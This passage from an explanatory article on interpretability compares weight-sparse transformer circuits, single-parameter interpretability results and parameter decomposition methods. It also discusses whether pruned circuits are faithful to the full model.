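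Sparse weights give the axes of the residual stream a meaning that they lack in ordinary models, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Each neuron can also connect to only a few axes, which makes it hard to spread a concept over many of them.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from dense models with the same overall loss.

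The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit's two neurons and its attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so an analyst might have found it by following the weights alone.

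In a circuit for nested lists, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The model should therefore fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did, even with the whole model running. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

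### What single weights do

With so few connections left, a single weight might have a describable purpose. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, tests this on Gao and colleagues' model, on a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on children's stories, and on Pythia-70m.

One method sets a single MLP weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is import or from". To score a rule, the method restores the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. It must also apply to at most half of all positions, which excludes rules that are true almost everywhere.

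| Model | Rule works on the text it came from | Rule works reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only non-zero weights. The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, higher than the reliable rates in the table. The table's figures are safer to use because they come from ten separate samples of new text. The absolute rates also changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture.

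Examining individual weights sometimes revealed more than examining the neuron they fed into. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, but its nine input weights matter for different kinds, such as one-digit or three-digit numbers. For another weight, in the circuit for quotation marks, no rule based on the current token alone described well when the weight mattered. Letting the rule also use the previous eight tokens raised its score from −0.98 to 0.83. Some of the weights without a rule may therefore have a purpose that short rules about nearby tokens can't express. Even a good rule describes only when a weight matters, and may not explain what it contributes.

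### Readable circuits that leave things out

Drori's 2026 post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises an objection to circuits like those of Gao and colleagues. A circuit is faithful if it does the task the same way as the full model. Pruning selects for small circuits that get the right answer, and a circuit can do that without being faithful.

Bushnaq and colleagues' paper contains a clear example, although in a dense model. After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When they searched for the smallest set of components that could make this prediction with all the others switched off, they found six, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895. The six make sense together, since some carry the information that a princess is female and others respond to the verb by promoting words like "her". But a circuit that gives "her" a much higher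 probability than the full model does must be missing something. When an adversary chose how far to switch on the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that took such interference into account kept 150 components, and even these were not completely robust.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that the same problem affects most work that finds circuits by masking. This includes Gao and colleagues' method, which judges a circuit with everything outside it frozen. They also removed each circuit from the full model, and performance on the task dropped sharply. This shows that the model needs the circuit, but it may need other parts as well. The failure on long nested lists is better evidence, because they predicted it from the circuit and tested it on the full model. The objection applies less to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's results, since they alter one weight at a time and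 leave the rest of the model running. However, a weight with a backup elsewhere in the model may appear to do nothing in their tests.

### Costs, repeatability and ordinary models

The SVD needs only the matrix and always gives the same answer unless singular values are tied, while all of the alternatives depend on data. If the text used for a decomposition never activates a mechanism, that mechanism has no effect on the losses. Its components may then stay mixed together or end up in the small difference that VPD allows between the components and the original weights. An analyst who has only the weights and the vocabulary therefore cannot use parameter decomposition.

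The learned methods also involve many choices. VPD's loss has five terms whose relative weights the researcher has to set, and the strength of the adversary affects which components count as important. The components start from random values, so another run could find different ones. The stable number of active components in VPD is reassuring, but two runs could find the same number of components with different directions. An analyst should therefore repeat the decomposition and check whether the same read and write directions return. This is easier than comparing two trained models, because both runs decompose the same weights and no rotation is needed to align them.

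Weight-sparse training is harder to repeat in this sense because a new random start produces a new model, which may assign its axes and neurons differently. It is also very inefficient. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it more readable but worse at prediction. Gao and colleagues could improve both readability and prediction by widening the model, but had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a limit that matters little for very small transformers.

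It is less clear what a sparse model reveals about an ordinary one. The shared failure on long lists suggests that dense models may also average over brackets, but different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs. To connect the two kinds of model directly, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention layer and MLP. They also run hybrids during training, in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest, and penalise any change from the dense model's predictions. They call their results preliminary. Matching predictions at every bridge would be much better evidence that the two models work alike than matching final outputs, but the sparse model could still compute each step differently between bridges.
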